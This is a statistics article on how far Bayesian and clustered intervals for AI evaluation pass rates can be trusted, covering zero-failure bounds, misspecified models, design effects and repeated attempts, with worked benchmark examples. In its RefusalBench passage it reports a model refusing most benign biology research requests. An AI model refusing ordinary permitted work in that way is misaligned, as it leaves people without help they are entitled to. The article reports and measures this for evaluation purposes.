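With Jeffreys' prior the bound is 0.64%. An evaluator who requires a failure rate below 0.8% would therefore approve the model under Jeffreys' prior and reject it under the flat prior. More requests lower both bounds but leave their ratio about the same. After 3,000 refusals and no failures, the bound is 0.10% under the flat prior and 0.064% under Jeffreys'. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 requests without a failure under the flat prior and about 1,900 under Jeffreys'.

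When a test produces no failures, a one-sided bound is better than the usual 95% credible interval, which cuts off 2.5% at each end. After 300 refusals in 300 prompts, the usual interval for the refusal rate runs from 98.8% to 99.99%. It excludes 100%, so if the model never fails, the interval always misses the true rate.

Coverage is one reason to prefer the flat prior here. If the true failure rate is slightly above 1.92/n, about 15% of tests produce no failures, and the Jeffreys bound is below the true rate in each of them, so its coverage is about 85%. In the Gamma limit, the flat-prior bound has at least 95% coverage at every failure rate because it matches the exact one-sided binomial bound. For 300 requests without a failure, the exact bound f solves (1 − f)^300 = 0.05, which also gives 0.99%.

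These bounds assume that the scorer records every real failure and that every failure it records is real. Both assumptions matter more when failures are rare, because a few false alarms can then outnumber the real failures.

### When the true rate is exactly zero

The classical theorem excludes true values on the boundary of the parameter space. Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, prove a version that covers them, and the Gamma limit is a special case of their result. Their motivating problem was medical imaging, where the concentration of a radioactive tracer can't be negative and is often exactly zero.

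At an interior value of the failure rate f, the average slope of the log-likelihood is zero, so the leading term in the Taylor expansion is quadratic and the posterior becomes normal. At the boundary, the slope can be nonzero. If a model never fails, the log-likelihood after n items is n log(1 − f), which is about −nf near zero. The likelihood is then about e^(−nf), so the posterior is approximately exponential if the prior density near zero is finite and positive. If the prior behaves like f^(a−1) near zero, the limit is a Gamma distribution with shape parameter a.

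The posterior also narrows faster when the true failure rate is zero. Quadrupling the number of items then cuts the interval to a quarter of its width, compared with half away from the boundary.

Both kinds of limit can occur in the same evaluation. Suppose an evaluator tests ten categories of harmful request, each with a fixed share of the items, and the model sometimes fails in nine categories but never in the tenth. By Bochkina and Green's theorem, the posteriors for the nine categories become normal, the posterior for the tenth becomes Gamma, and these limits are independent.

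If a model guesses on four-option questions and the analyst has ruled out pass rates below 25%, the average slope at 25% is still zero, so the limit is a normal curve cut off at 25% rather than a Gamma distribution. It narrows at the usual 1/√n rate.

Bochkina and Green point out that if the true rate is zero, a smaller prior parameter a always gives a shorter interval that still contains the truth. For Poisson counts, which lead to the same Gamma limit, the interval's upper bound is 1.92/n with a = ½ and 0.27/n with a = 0.05. They note that the analyst can make the interval arbitrarily short, even with a single observation, so there seems to be no limit on efficiency like the one in the interior.

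The short intervals can miss a true failure rate close to zero. If the true rate is slightly above 0.27/n, a test finds no failures about 76% of the time, and the bound of 0.27/n is then too low. An evaluator can't know in advance that the rate is exactly zero, so this apparent precision comes from the prior and is not evidence that the model is safe.

The formula for the Beta posterior is exact for any number of items and failures, and computing its quantiles requires no normal approximation. But when failures are rare, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem no longer ensures that the interval has the right coverage or that the prior hardly matters. If the items are independent and the scorer is correct, an evaluator can check the coverage by adding up binomial probabilities, as in the coverage table, and check the prior's influence by reporting the bound under more than one prior.

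## What does the theorem prove when the model is wrong?

All the calculations so far assumed the binomial model, in which items are independent and share one pass probability. If that model is wrong, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and it looks the same as it would if the model were right. A model is *misspecified* when the distribution that produced the data is not among those the model allows.

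Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior of a misspecified model still becomes normal, under conditions much like the classical ones. It concentrates on the best-fitting parameter value, which may or may not be the number the evaluator wants, and its width usually differs from the width needed for correct coverage. Earlier authors had shown where such a posterior concentrates and that its mean is approximately normal, but Kleijn and van der Vaart were somewhat surprised that the full posterior "appears to have been neglected".

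### The value on which the posterior concentrates

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on tasks that are equally likely to have one step or two. The evaluator assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability θ, so the agent would pass a one-step task with probability θ and a two-step task with probability θ². In reality, the agent passes 90% of one-step tasks and 60% of two-step tasks. No value of θ fits both rates, since 0.9² is 0.81.

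Divided by the number of tasks, the log-likelihood approaches its average over the real distribution of results:

½[0.9 log θ + 0.1 log(1 − θ)] + ½[0.6 log θ² + 0.4 log(1 − θ²)].

Its slope is zero where 3θ² + 0.1θ − 2.1 = 0, so it peaks at θ = 82.0%. As the number of tasks grows, the likelihood of any other value becomes negligible by comparison, and the posterior concentrates at 82.0%. The fitted model therefore gives the wrong pass rate for both kinds of task, with 82% for one-step tasks and 67% for two-step tasks.

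Statisticians call this limit the *pseudo-true value*, θ*. It minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the real distribution p₀ and the model's distribution p_θ:

KL = E₀[log p₀(X)] − E₀[log p_θ(X)],

where E₀ is an average over real data. The first term doesn't contain θ, so the smallest divergence goes with the largest average log-likelihood. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In a correct model, then, θ* is simply the true value θ₀.

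Kleijn and van der Vaart call the credible sets of a misspecified model "correctly centered", meaning centred on θ*. *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016) uses the same phrase and gives an example in which the true value is 0 but the posterior concentrates around −0.056.

A wrong model can also have the right centre. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, studied data that arise in several random stages, as in cosmology, where calculating the exact likelihood takes too much computation. Analysts often replace it with a normal likelihood with the same mean and covariance. Koers and colleagues prove that θ* is then the true parameter, provided that different parameter values give different means or covariances, but the width can still be wrong. They were partly motivated by published estimates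 of the universe's expansion rate whose error bars don't overlap, which could reflect statistical error or a difference between the models.

### Two variances that no longer agree

The variances of the posterior and the estimate still depend on the score variance V and the curvature D, which are now evaluated at θ* and averaged over the real distribution of the data. The Taylor expansion for the posterior is unchanged and gives a normal curve around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ with variance 1/(nD).

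For the estimate, expand the slope of the log-likelihood around θ*. The slope is zero at θ̂, so

0 ≈ (sum of the n scores at θ*) − nD(θ̂ − θ*).

The scores average zero because θ* maximises the average log-likelihood. If the items are independent draws from one distribution, the sum of their scores has variance nV, so the estimate again has variance V/(nD²). This is called the *sandwich variance* because, with several parameters, it becomes the matrix D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, where V is between two copies of D⁻¹.

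To see why V = D in a correct model but not in general, write p for the model's probability of a result, and p′ and p″ for its derivatives with respect to θ. Differentiating log p twice gives

−(log p)″ = (p′/p)² − p″/p.

Averaged over the real data at θ*, this becomes

D = V − E₀[p″/p].

If the model with parameter θ* generated the data, the last average is the sum of p″ over all possible results. That sum is zero because it is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. If some other distribution generated the data, the average can be positive or negative.

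Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem for independent, identically distributed data can now be written as

sup over B of |posterior probability of B − Normal(θ̂, 1/(nD)) probability of B| → 0,

where the convergence is in probability under the real distribution. The theorem's conditions are mostly the classical ones, with θ* in place of θ₀. In addition, θ* must be the only best-fitting value, and the log-likelihood must not change too steeply with θ near it. A pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 meets these requirements. Koers and colleagues prove a version with weaker smoothness conditions that also covers dependent observations.

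(The literature doesn't agree on the letters. Bochkina uses D and V as here, whereas Kleijn and van der Vaart call the curvature V, as do Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*. The introduction to the 2012 paper also prints the inverse of the sandwich matrix by mistake. The correct version follows its Lemma 2.2.)

Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior mean and median also have the sandwich variance, so using either as the estimate doesn't remove the mismatch. Bochkina notes that this is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator of θ* can have when the real distribution is unknown. The estimate is therefore as precise as it can be, but the posterior's spread is the wrong measure of its uncertainty.

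### Coverage of the pseudo-true value

In large samples the 95% credible interval runs from θ̂ − 1.96/√(nD) to θ̂ + 1.96/√(nD). It contains θ* when θ̂ lands within 1.96/√(nD) of θ*. The standard deviation of θ̂ is √V/(D√n), so the allowed distance is 1.96·√(D/V) standard deviations, and

coverage = 2Φ(1.96·√(D/V)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before.

| V/D | Width relative to a correct 95% interval | Coverage of θ* | Share of intervals entirely above θ* |
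|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 67.3% | 16.4% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 51.2% | 24.4% |

The last column matters for safety tests, where an interval entirely above θ* overstates how often the model behaves well. At V/D = 4, this happens in about one evaluation in six.

The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a coverage of 67.3% stays at 67.3% however many items the evaluator adds.

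Kleijn and van der Vaart show that coverage can be too high or too low, using a model that assumes normal data with variance 1 when the real variance is σ². Here D = 1 and V = σ², so V/D = σ². Coverage is close to 100% when σ² is very small and close to zero when it is very large. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set "well-calibrated" if its coverage of θ* reaches the stated level in the limit, which here requires σ² = 1.

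In the example of one- and two-step tasks, V is 9.02 and D is 9.35, so V/D is 0.96, and the interval contains θ* in 95.4% of evaluations. With 200 tasks, a typical interval would run from 77.5% to 86.5%. Its width is almost exactly right for θ*, but θ* is not the quantity of interest, and the interval excludes the 90% pass rate on one-step tasks.

When the evaluation model has several parameters, both errors can occur at once. Koers and colleagues point out that the posterior variance of a parameter, or of a combination of parameters, can be larger than, smaller than or equal to the corresponding sandwich variance. Credible intervals could therefore be too narrow for an AI model's average pass rate and too wide for the gap between two categories.

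### Miller's theorem

Miller proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem that needs no probability model for the data, and in fact no data at all. It concerns any sequence of densities proportional to

exp(−n f_n(θ)) × prior density.

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, f_n is the log-likelihood divided by n, with its sign reversed. The theorem treats f_n as a given sequence of functions with nothing random about it. For one parameter, a convenient set of conditions is:

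- f_n(θ) approaches a limit f(θ) for every θ.
- Every f_n is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight.
- At some θ₀ inside the range, f has slope zero and a positive second derivative.
- The third derivatives of all the f_n stay below a common bound near θ₀.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀.

The total variation distance between the density and a normal density centred where f_n is smallest, with variance 1/(n f″(θ₀)), then goes to zero. Miller also gives a version that replaces convexity with the condition that f_n stays clearly above its minimum away from θ₀.

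To apply this to the Beta posterior, let p_n be the share of passes among the first n items, and suppose that it settles at some q strictly between 0 and 1. Then

f_n(θ) = −p_n log θ − (1 − p_n) log(1 − θ).

The limit f has the same form with q in place of p_n. The second derivative of f_n is p_n/θ² + (1 − p_n)/(1 − θ)², which is never negative, so f_n is convex. The slope of f is zero at θ = q, where its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)). The data enter the third derivative only through p_n, which lies between 0 and 1, so a common bound exists on any interval that stays away from 0 and 1. All the conditions on f_n hold, and with a flat prior

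posterior of θ ≈ Normal(p_n, q(1 − q)/n).

This argument does not assume independence. The Beta posterior approaches a Gaussian as long as the share of passes converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, even if the items are copies of one another or the model passes and fails in strict alternation.

Suppose a provider has two versions of a model, one that passes 70% of items and one that passes 90%. At the start of each evaluation, it picks one with equal probability and uses it throughout. With 2,000 items, the posterior is very nearly normal, and its 95% interval typically runs from about 68% to 72% for the first version or from about 88.7% to 91.3% for the second. An evaluator who wants the service's average pass rate, 80%, practically never gets an interval that contains it, but one who wants the pass rate of the version used gets about 95% coverage.

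A bell-shaped posterior for a pass rate is evidence that the test produced many passes and many failures. Given the same counts, the posterior would have the same shape however the items depended on each other, so its shape is not evidence that the interval is valid.

Miller doesn't apply the earlier coverage theorem to the paper's examples because the theorem requires the variances to match, and they usually don't when the model is wrong. One exception is a likelihood that describes each observation correctly but ignores dependence between observations. Coverage is then correct in the limit if the scores are uncorrelated and the estimate is approximately normal, even if the observations are not independent.

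For passes and failures, this leads to a simple formula. Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a failure. The score at θ* is (x − θ*)/(θ*(1 − θ*)), so the sum of the scores depends only on the number of passes. If V now stands for the variance of that sum divided by n, which allows for dependence, then

V/D = (real variance of the number of passes) / (nθ*(1 − θ*)).

The denominator is the variance that the binomial model assumes. When the evaluator pasted every result in twice, the real variance was twice the binomial one, and the coverage was 83%. For the fixed list of 200 requests, the variance of the number of refusals was 5, while the binomial model assumed 9.5. V/D is therefore about 0.53, and the coverage formula gives 99.3%, as before. When items share a template or a passage, V/D can be well above 1.

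### Why independent passes and failures fit the model

A distribution on the values 0 and 1 has only one free number, the probability q of a 1, so every such distribution is a Bernoulli distribution, the binomial model for a single item. If n results are independent and each is a pass with probability q, the analysis uses exactly the right likelihood, at θ = q. The model therefore cannot be misspecified when passes and failures are independent and identically distributed, and θ* = q.

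The equality D = V follows, and it can also be checked directly. The squared score is 1/θ² after a pass and 1/(1 − θ)² after a failure. The curvature, which is the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood, takes the same two values, so the two quantities are equal for each result before any averaging. In the earlier formula, p″ is zero because the probabilities θ and 1 − θ are linear in θ.

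Most models for other kinds of data lack this property. Independent completion times need not follow an exponential distribution, and independent error counts need not follow a Poisson distribution. A model for a test with three grades does have the property if the analyst gives each grade its own probability.

So if the interval for a single pass rate goes wrong in a large sample, the cause must be something other than the distribution of one result. Results may depend on one another, as in the duplicated file. Items may also have different pass probabilities. This matters when the target is the rate on a fixed list, because the results are then independent but not identically distributed. It causes no problem when the items are a random sample from the target population, as in the earlier refusal example. Finally, the score may not measure what the evaluator wants. The posterior concentrates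 on the scored pass rate, which an unreliable scorer can move away from the true one.

Finally, the analyst may have added structure to the single rate, for example by assuming that two-step tasks pass with probability θ². Logistic regression is a more common example. It models the log-odds of a pass as a straight line in some feature of the item, such as task length. The resulting curve approaches 100% at one end, so it cannot fit an agent that fails 5% of even the most trivial tasks. Miller shows that the posterior for the coefficients becomes normal anyway, provided that items are drawn independently, the prior is well behaved, best-fitting coefficients exist, no feature is redundant, and the features have finite third moments.

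For a single coefficient on a feature z, the mismatch in a logistic regression is

V − D = average of (q − p)(1 − 2p)z²,

where q is the real pass probability at z and p is the fitted one. If the curve is right everywhere, q = p and the mismatch disappears. Otherwise the effect on the width depends on where the curve fits badly, and items with large values of z count most.

### Partial credit

Many benchmarks give each response a mark between 0 and 1, such as the share of rubric points it earned. An analyst might add up the marks and treat the total as a number of passes. Then 200 responses with an average mark of 0.7 would count as 140 passes and give a Beta(141, 61) posterior.

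For a mark y, this analysis uses the log-likelihood

y log θ + (1 − y) log(1 − θ).

The exponential of the Bernoulli log-likelihood is not a probability distribution for marks between 0 and 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart state their theorem for probability models, but Miller's theorem applies here because it depends only on the sequence f_n. The posterior becomes normal around the average mark, with curvature D = 1/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected mark.

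The score at μ is (y − μ)/(μ(1 − μ)), so for independent marks from the same distribution

V/D = Var(y) / (μ(1 − μ)).

This ratio is never more than 1. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its own square, so the average of y² is at most μ, and

Var(y) = E[y²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The two sides are equal only if every mark is 0 or 1. Any real partial credit makes the interval too wide.

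The excess can be large. If the marks have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, V/D is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. With 200 responses, the binomial interval is about 0.7 ± 0.064, while an interval based on the marks' own variance is 0.7 ± 0.028. The nominal 95% binomial interval therefore has more than 99.99% coverage. Using the marks' own variance, an evaluator would need only 38 responses to get an interval as narrow as the binomial one from 200.

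The error reverses if the analyst counts points instead of responses. Suppose each response is marked out of ten, and the analyst enters the same data as 1,400 passes in 2,000 trials. V/D rises tenfold to 1.9, and coverage falls to about 84%. The points within a response are not independent trials, because a good response tends to earn most of them together.

### When the posterior has no normal limit

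An evaluation model with a single unrestricted pass rate has one best-fitting value and positive curvature, unless the AI under test always passes or always fails. Richer or more restricted evaluation models can lack either property.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which version of a model a provider is serving. The older version passes 40% of items and the newer one 60%, and the analysis allows only these two rates, with equal prior probability. In fact the provider is serving a third version that passes 50%. Both permitted values are equally far from the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. After s passes in n items, the posterior odds in favour of 60% are

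1.5^(2s − n).

The exponent is the number of passes minus the number of failures, and its typical size grows like √n. The posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on one of the two values in about 44% of evaluations with 200 items and about 94% of those with 20,000. Each value is favored half the time, and if the evaluator keeps adding items, the posterior repeatedly switches from near-certainty in one value to near-certainty in the other.

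A misspecified posterior concentrates on the set of parameter values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first analysis of this behavior. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) also gives an example showing that if this set has more than one member, the posterior need not converge to any distribution over it.

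Zero curvature is a different problem, and it can occur even when the evaluation model is correct. Suppose an analyst suspects that a benchmark is an equal mix of unlabeled easy and hard items, with pass rates of ½ + ψ and ½ − ψ, and gives the AI two independent attempts at each item. The two attempts agree with probability ½ + 2ψ². If all the items are equally difficult, the true ψ is zero. The average log-likelihood per item falls by about 8ψ⁴ as ψ moves away from zero, so its second derivative at the peak is zero and 1/(nD) is undefined. The posterior for ψ is not Gaussian and can have two peaks. Its width shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many items.

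Sometimes no best-fitting value exists. Miller describes fitting a normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If the model's variance is fixed and the prior is flat, the posterior is exactly normal at every sample size and narrows as the sample grows. But its centre is the sample average, and the average of n standard Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single observation. Even after a million observations, the posterior's centre has a 50% chance of being more than one unit from the middle of the Cauchy distribution.

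Finally, misspecification can push θ* to the boundary of the permitted range. An analyst who assumes that a model can't do worse than guessing might restrict the pass rate on four-option questions to 25% or more. If the model really passes 20%, perhaps because the wrong options are designed to attract it, the best-fitting permitted value is 25%. At that value, the average log-likelihood per item falls at a rate of 0.27 per unit of θ. Bochkina and Green's version of the theorem, which allows for misspecification, gives the posterior an exponential limit if the prior density is finite and positive at 25%. With 2,000 items, 95% of the posterior lies between 25.0% and about 25.5%. An evaluator can detect the error by comparing this interval with the observed pass rate of about 20%.

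## What happens when items are related or differ in difficulty?

Besides rewordings of one template, a benchmark may contain ten reading questions about one passage or dozens of coding tasks from one software repository. Whatever related items share, such as a passage or repository, is their *source*. Results on items from one source tend to agree, so the number of passes varies more from one evaluation to the next than it would under the binomial model. V/D is the ratio of the real variance to the binomial variance, so calculating the real variance shows how much coverage suffers.

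### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has n items, m from each source, and the evaluator drew the sources at random from a large population. Each source has its own pass rate, and these rates average θ. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the variance of the source pass rates divided by θ(1 − θ), the variance of a single result. It is 0 if all sources have the same pass rate, and 1 if the model passes every item from some sources and none from the rest.

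The variance of the number of passes is the sum of the n single-item variances plus the covariances of all pairs of different items, counting each pair in both orders. Items from different sources have zero covariance. Two items from one source share that source's pass rate, so their covariance is the variance of those rates, ρθ(1 − θ). Every item has m − 1 companions, which makes n(m − 1) such pairs, and the total is

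nθ(1 − θ) + n(m − 1)ρθ(1 − θ) = nθ(1 − θ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing by the binomial variance nθ(1 − θ) leaves only that factor, so

V/D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the coverage formula for a misspecified model applies with this value.

Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, which produces a design effect of 1.9. On a test of 200 requests, the Beta interval would then cover the population rate about 84% of the time, and the 200 requests would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4.

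If groups differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which can be far above the average size. For example, if 50 of 100 items share one source and the other 50 each have their own, the average group has about two items, but the correct m is 25.5. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is then 3.45, not the 1.1 that the average group size would give.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models give in to users' mistaken opinions, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. The intraclass correlation by prompt was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716 responses. As the paper reports, its published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, although its main effects have the same direction in a corrected analysis.

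Related items are especially misleading when a test finds no failures. After 300 refusals in 300 independent requests, the flat-prior upper bound on the failure rate was 0.99%. If the requests are ten rewordings of each of 30 templates, and the model always treats rewordings alike, the test is equivalent to 30 independent requests and the bound is 9.2%. Kaur shows that any positive correlation raises the chance of seeing no failures at a given failure rate.

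The problem comes from how the evaluator picks items. An evaluator who draws 200 requests one by one from a pool of a million will rarely draw two from the same template, so the binomial model is nearly right no matter how strongly templates affect the results.

### One posterior, too narrow and too wide

Results from several attempts at one item are also related, because they depend on the same item. Suppose a model passes half the items in a population with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, so that θ = 50%. An evaluator draws 200 items and runs the model once on each.

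As in the earlier refusal example, the binomial variance is right for the population but too large for the fixed list. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per result. When the same list is rerun, the actual variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 per result for both easy and hard items, so V/D is 0.0475/0.25 = 0.19 and the interval for the fixed list is about 2.3 times too wide.

Suppose the evaluator now makes five attempts at each item and enters the 1,000 results as if they were independent. The items' pass probabilities lie 0.45 on either side of the mean, so their variance is 0.2025, and ρ = 0.2025/0.25 = 0.81. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24, so the interval is about half the correct width for the population rate, and its coverage falls to about 66%. For the fixed list, V/D is still 0.19, because the real and assumed variances both grow fivefold, and the same interval is 2.3 times the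 correct width.

| Attempts per item | SD of pooled posterior | Real SD, new list each time | Real SD, same list | Coverage, population | Coverage, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 points | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 0.7 points | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 3.2 points | 0.3 points | 37% | over 99.9% |

In general, let B be the variance of the pass probabilities between items and W the average variance of a single attempt at a given item. With R attempts at each of n items, the score's variance is

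(B + W/R)/n for the population, and W/(nR) for the fixed list.

Extra attempts shrink only W/R. An evaluator who wants the population rate should average the attempts at each item and then calculate the standard error from the n averages. The interval for the fixed list requires an estimate of W, which takes at least two attempts per item.

Two tests with the same score can have quite different values of B and W. NIST found that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one logic question, but varied more from problem to problem. At equal scores, the fixed-list interval should therefore be narrower for the table problems. The binomial calculation can't show this difference because it uses only the total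 score.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on real results. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, and LeetCode's judge marked the solutions. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744. The interval from pooling all attempts was too narrow for new problems, by a median factor of 2.05, and too wide for the 99 problems themselves, by a factor of 1.96. With corrected intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

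They also simulated new data that matched three of the models. The pooled 95% interval contained the population rate in 66.6%, 71.5% and 60.2% of the simulations. The design-effect calculation gives 67.0%, 71.5% and 62.7%.

More attempts would have helped little, since even unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's population interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. That figure depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 for most models, so attempts probably agreed more often than they would at the higher temperatures common in other coding evaluations.

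### Twelve prompts, five attempts each

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often language models refuse biology research requests, most of them about protein design. One supplementary test compares several system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. For each combination of model, system prompt and risk level, it used 12 requests with five attempts at each, and Weidener and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals with n = 60. Under the standard system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of 60 attempts at benign requests, for an interval from 81.9% to 96.4%. (Refusing a benign request is a fault, but this makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

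If the five attempts at a request always agreed, the real evidence would be 11 refusals in 12 requests. The Wilson interval would then run from 64.6% to 98.5%, more than twice as wide.

Attempts at the same request appear to have agreed strongly, judging by the published percentages. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were each tested on benign requests under five system-prompt conditions, which gives ten counts out of 60. Two are 60, seven are smaller multiples of five (25, 30, 50 or 55), and one is 37. Every count would be a multiple of five if attempts at the same request always agreed, but only about a fifth would be if attempts were independent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the eight counts below 60 all come from the same 12 requests and can be multiples of five even when some attempts disagree.

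Weidener and colleagues allow for related attempts in a regression that compares providers, and report an intraclass correlation by prompt of only about 0.022. That figure is the wrong one to use for a single model's interval, which depends on how far that model's own attempts at a prompt agree. It measures how much of the variation the prompt explains across a whole panel of models with widely different refusal rates.

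The same issue arises in the main study, which includes 15 requests that every model should refuse. Seven models each refused in all 75 attempts, and the published interval is 95.1% to 100%. If attempts at the same request were perfectly correlated, the interval would be 79.6% to 100%. We can't tell from the data which is closer, because ρ can't be estimated without variation in the results, and every result is a refusal.

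For the fixed list of 12 requests, using n = 60 makes the interval too wide instead. The claim about benign biology requests in general has a further weakness. Weidener and colleagues took the first two sets of requests by identifier in each of six subject areas, which prevents cherry-picking but does not give a random sample.

Readers of safety reports often lack even these counts. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, describes a test of 328 prompts. For four of them, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the test drew five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often an individual response, which is what a user receives, is harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures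 from frontier developers, Kaur found none that reported how results depended on one another.

### More items from the same sources

If each new group of items comes from a new source, the design effect stays fixed and adding items does not change coverage. If an evaluator instead writes more items for the sources already in the benchmark, the number of items per source, m, grows. The design effect grows with it, and coverage of the population rate falls.

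Suppose there are 20 templates with ρ = 0.1, and the population pass rate is 80%.

| Items per template | Total items | SD of posterior | Real SD of score | Coverage, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points | 15% |

With J sources, the score's real variance is θ(1 − θ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(Jm). As m grows, this approaches θ(1 − θ)ρ/J, which is above zero for any fixed J, because even knowing the pass rates on 20 templates exactly would leave uncertainty about all the others. The posterior variance θ(1 − θ)/(Jm) still goes to zero, so the interval keeps narrowing after its center has stopped getting closer to the population rate. For large m, coverage is approximately 1.56/√(mρ), which tends to zero.

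The posterior still becomes normal, centered on the average pass rate of the 20 templates. If that average is the target, V/D is 1 − ρ = 0.9, and the interval covers it about 96% of the time at every size in the table. An evaluator who automatically generates thousands of rewordings will therefore get a precise interval that is roughly valid for those 20 templates but misleading about templates in general.

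### Clustered standard errors

Economists and other social scientists met this problem long before AI evaluators did, and their usual remedy is the *clustered standard error*. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for language model benchmarks. (He is not the Miller who proved the coverage theorem.) Write x for an item's result and x̄ for the overall score. For each source, add up the differences x − x̄ over its items and square the total. Then

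(clustered standard error)² = (sum of these squares over all sources) / n².

The formula adds the differences within each source before squaring, so agreement within a source increases the standard error. If every source has one item, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. If all the items in a source always agree, the source counts as a single observation. The formula uses the sandwich variance V/(nD²), with V estimated from the totals for each source, and doesn't require a value of ρ or groups of equal size.

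Evan Miller computed clustered standard errors for three benchmarks using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has translations of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. An ordinary 95% interval would therefore have coverage of about 48% on DROP, 70% on MGSM and 93% on RACE-H. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to a question as if they were independent. In its summary of the work, Anthropic advises evaluators to cluster on the unit they sampled at random, such as the passage.

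Later tests found that clustered intervals work with many sources and fail with few. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, with 99 problems as the sources, clustered normal intervals contained the population rate 92.7% to 94.9% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with questions grouped by task, and neither ordinary nor clustered intervals had the right coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried.

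With J sources, the formula estimates a variance from only J totals. It uses differences from the observed score, which is closer to the data than the population rate is, so the estimate averages about (J − 1)/J of the true variance. The estimate is also noisy, and the multiplier 1.96 does not correct for this. Even in an ideal case with equal groups and normally distributed source averages, an interval of ±1.96 clustered standard errors covers the population rate about 93% of the time with 20 sources, 90% with 10, 85% with five and 60% with two. With one source, the differences add up to zero, so the interval has no width.

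*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 sources and puts the false-alarm rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20 sources. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied texts grouped by writer. Formula-based intervals were accurate only with adjustments to both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. The second adjustment replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten sources and 12.7 for two. An interval that uses 12.7 may be valid, but it will usually be too wide to be useful.

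### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Some benchmarks have too few sources to show how much sources differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can supply that information. Qiu estimated ρ on one part of the data and used it to predict how much a score's standard deviation grows when an evaluator takes the same number of items from fewer sources. Qiu then compared the prediction with repeated draws from the other part. The target was the score over the whole pool from which the items were drawn.

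The first benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and fills each with different names and numbers. Qiu used 250 templates derived from 100 original questions, with 20 versions of each, and generated 64 attempts per version with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The simulated evaluations differed only in the number of templates; each had 100 items, 16 attempts per item and the same mix of difficulty levels. The pilot data came from 15 randomly chosen original questions, and the median ρ over 20 such draws was 0.74.

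| Templates × items per template | SD of score | Coverage predicted from ρ = 0.74 | Coverage measured | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 86% | 92% | 97% |
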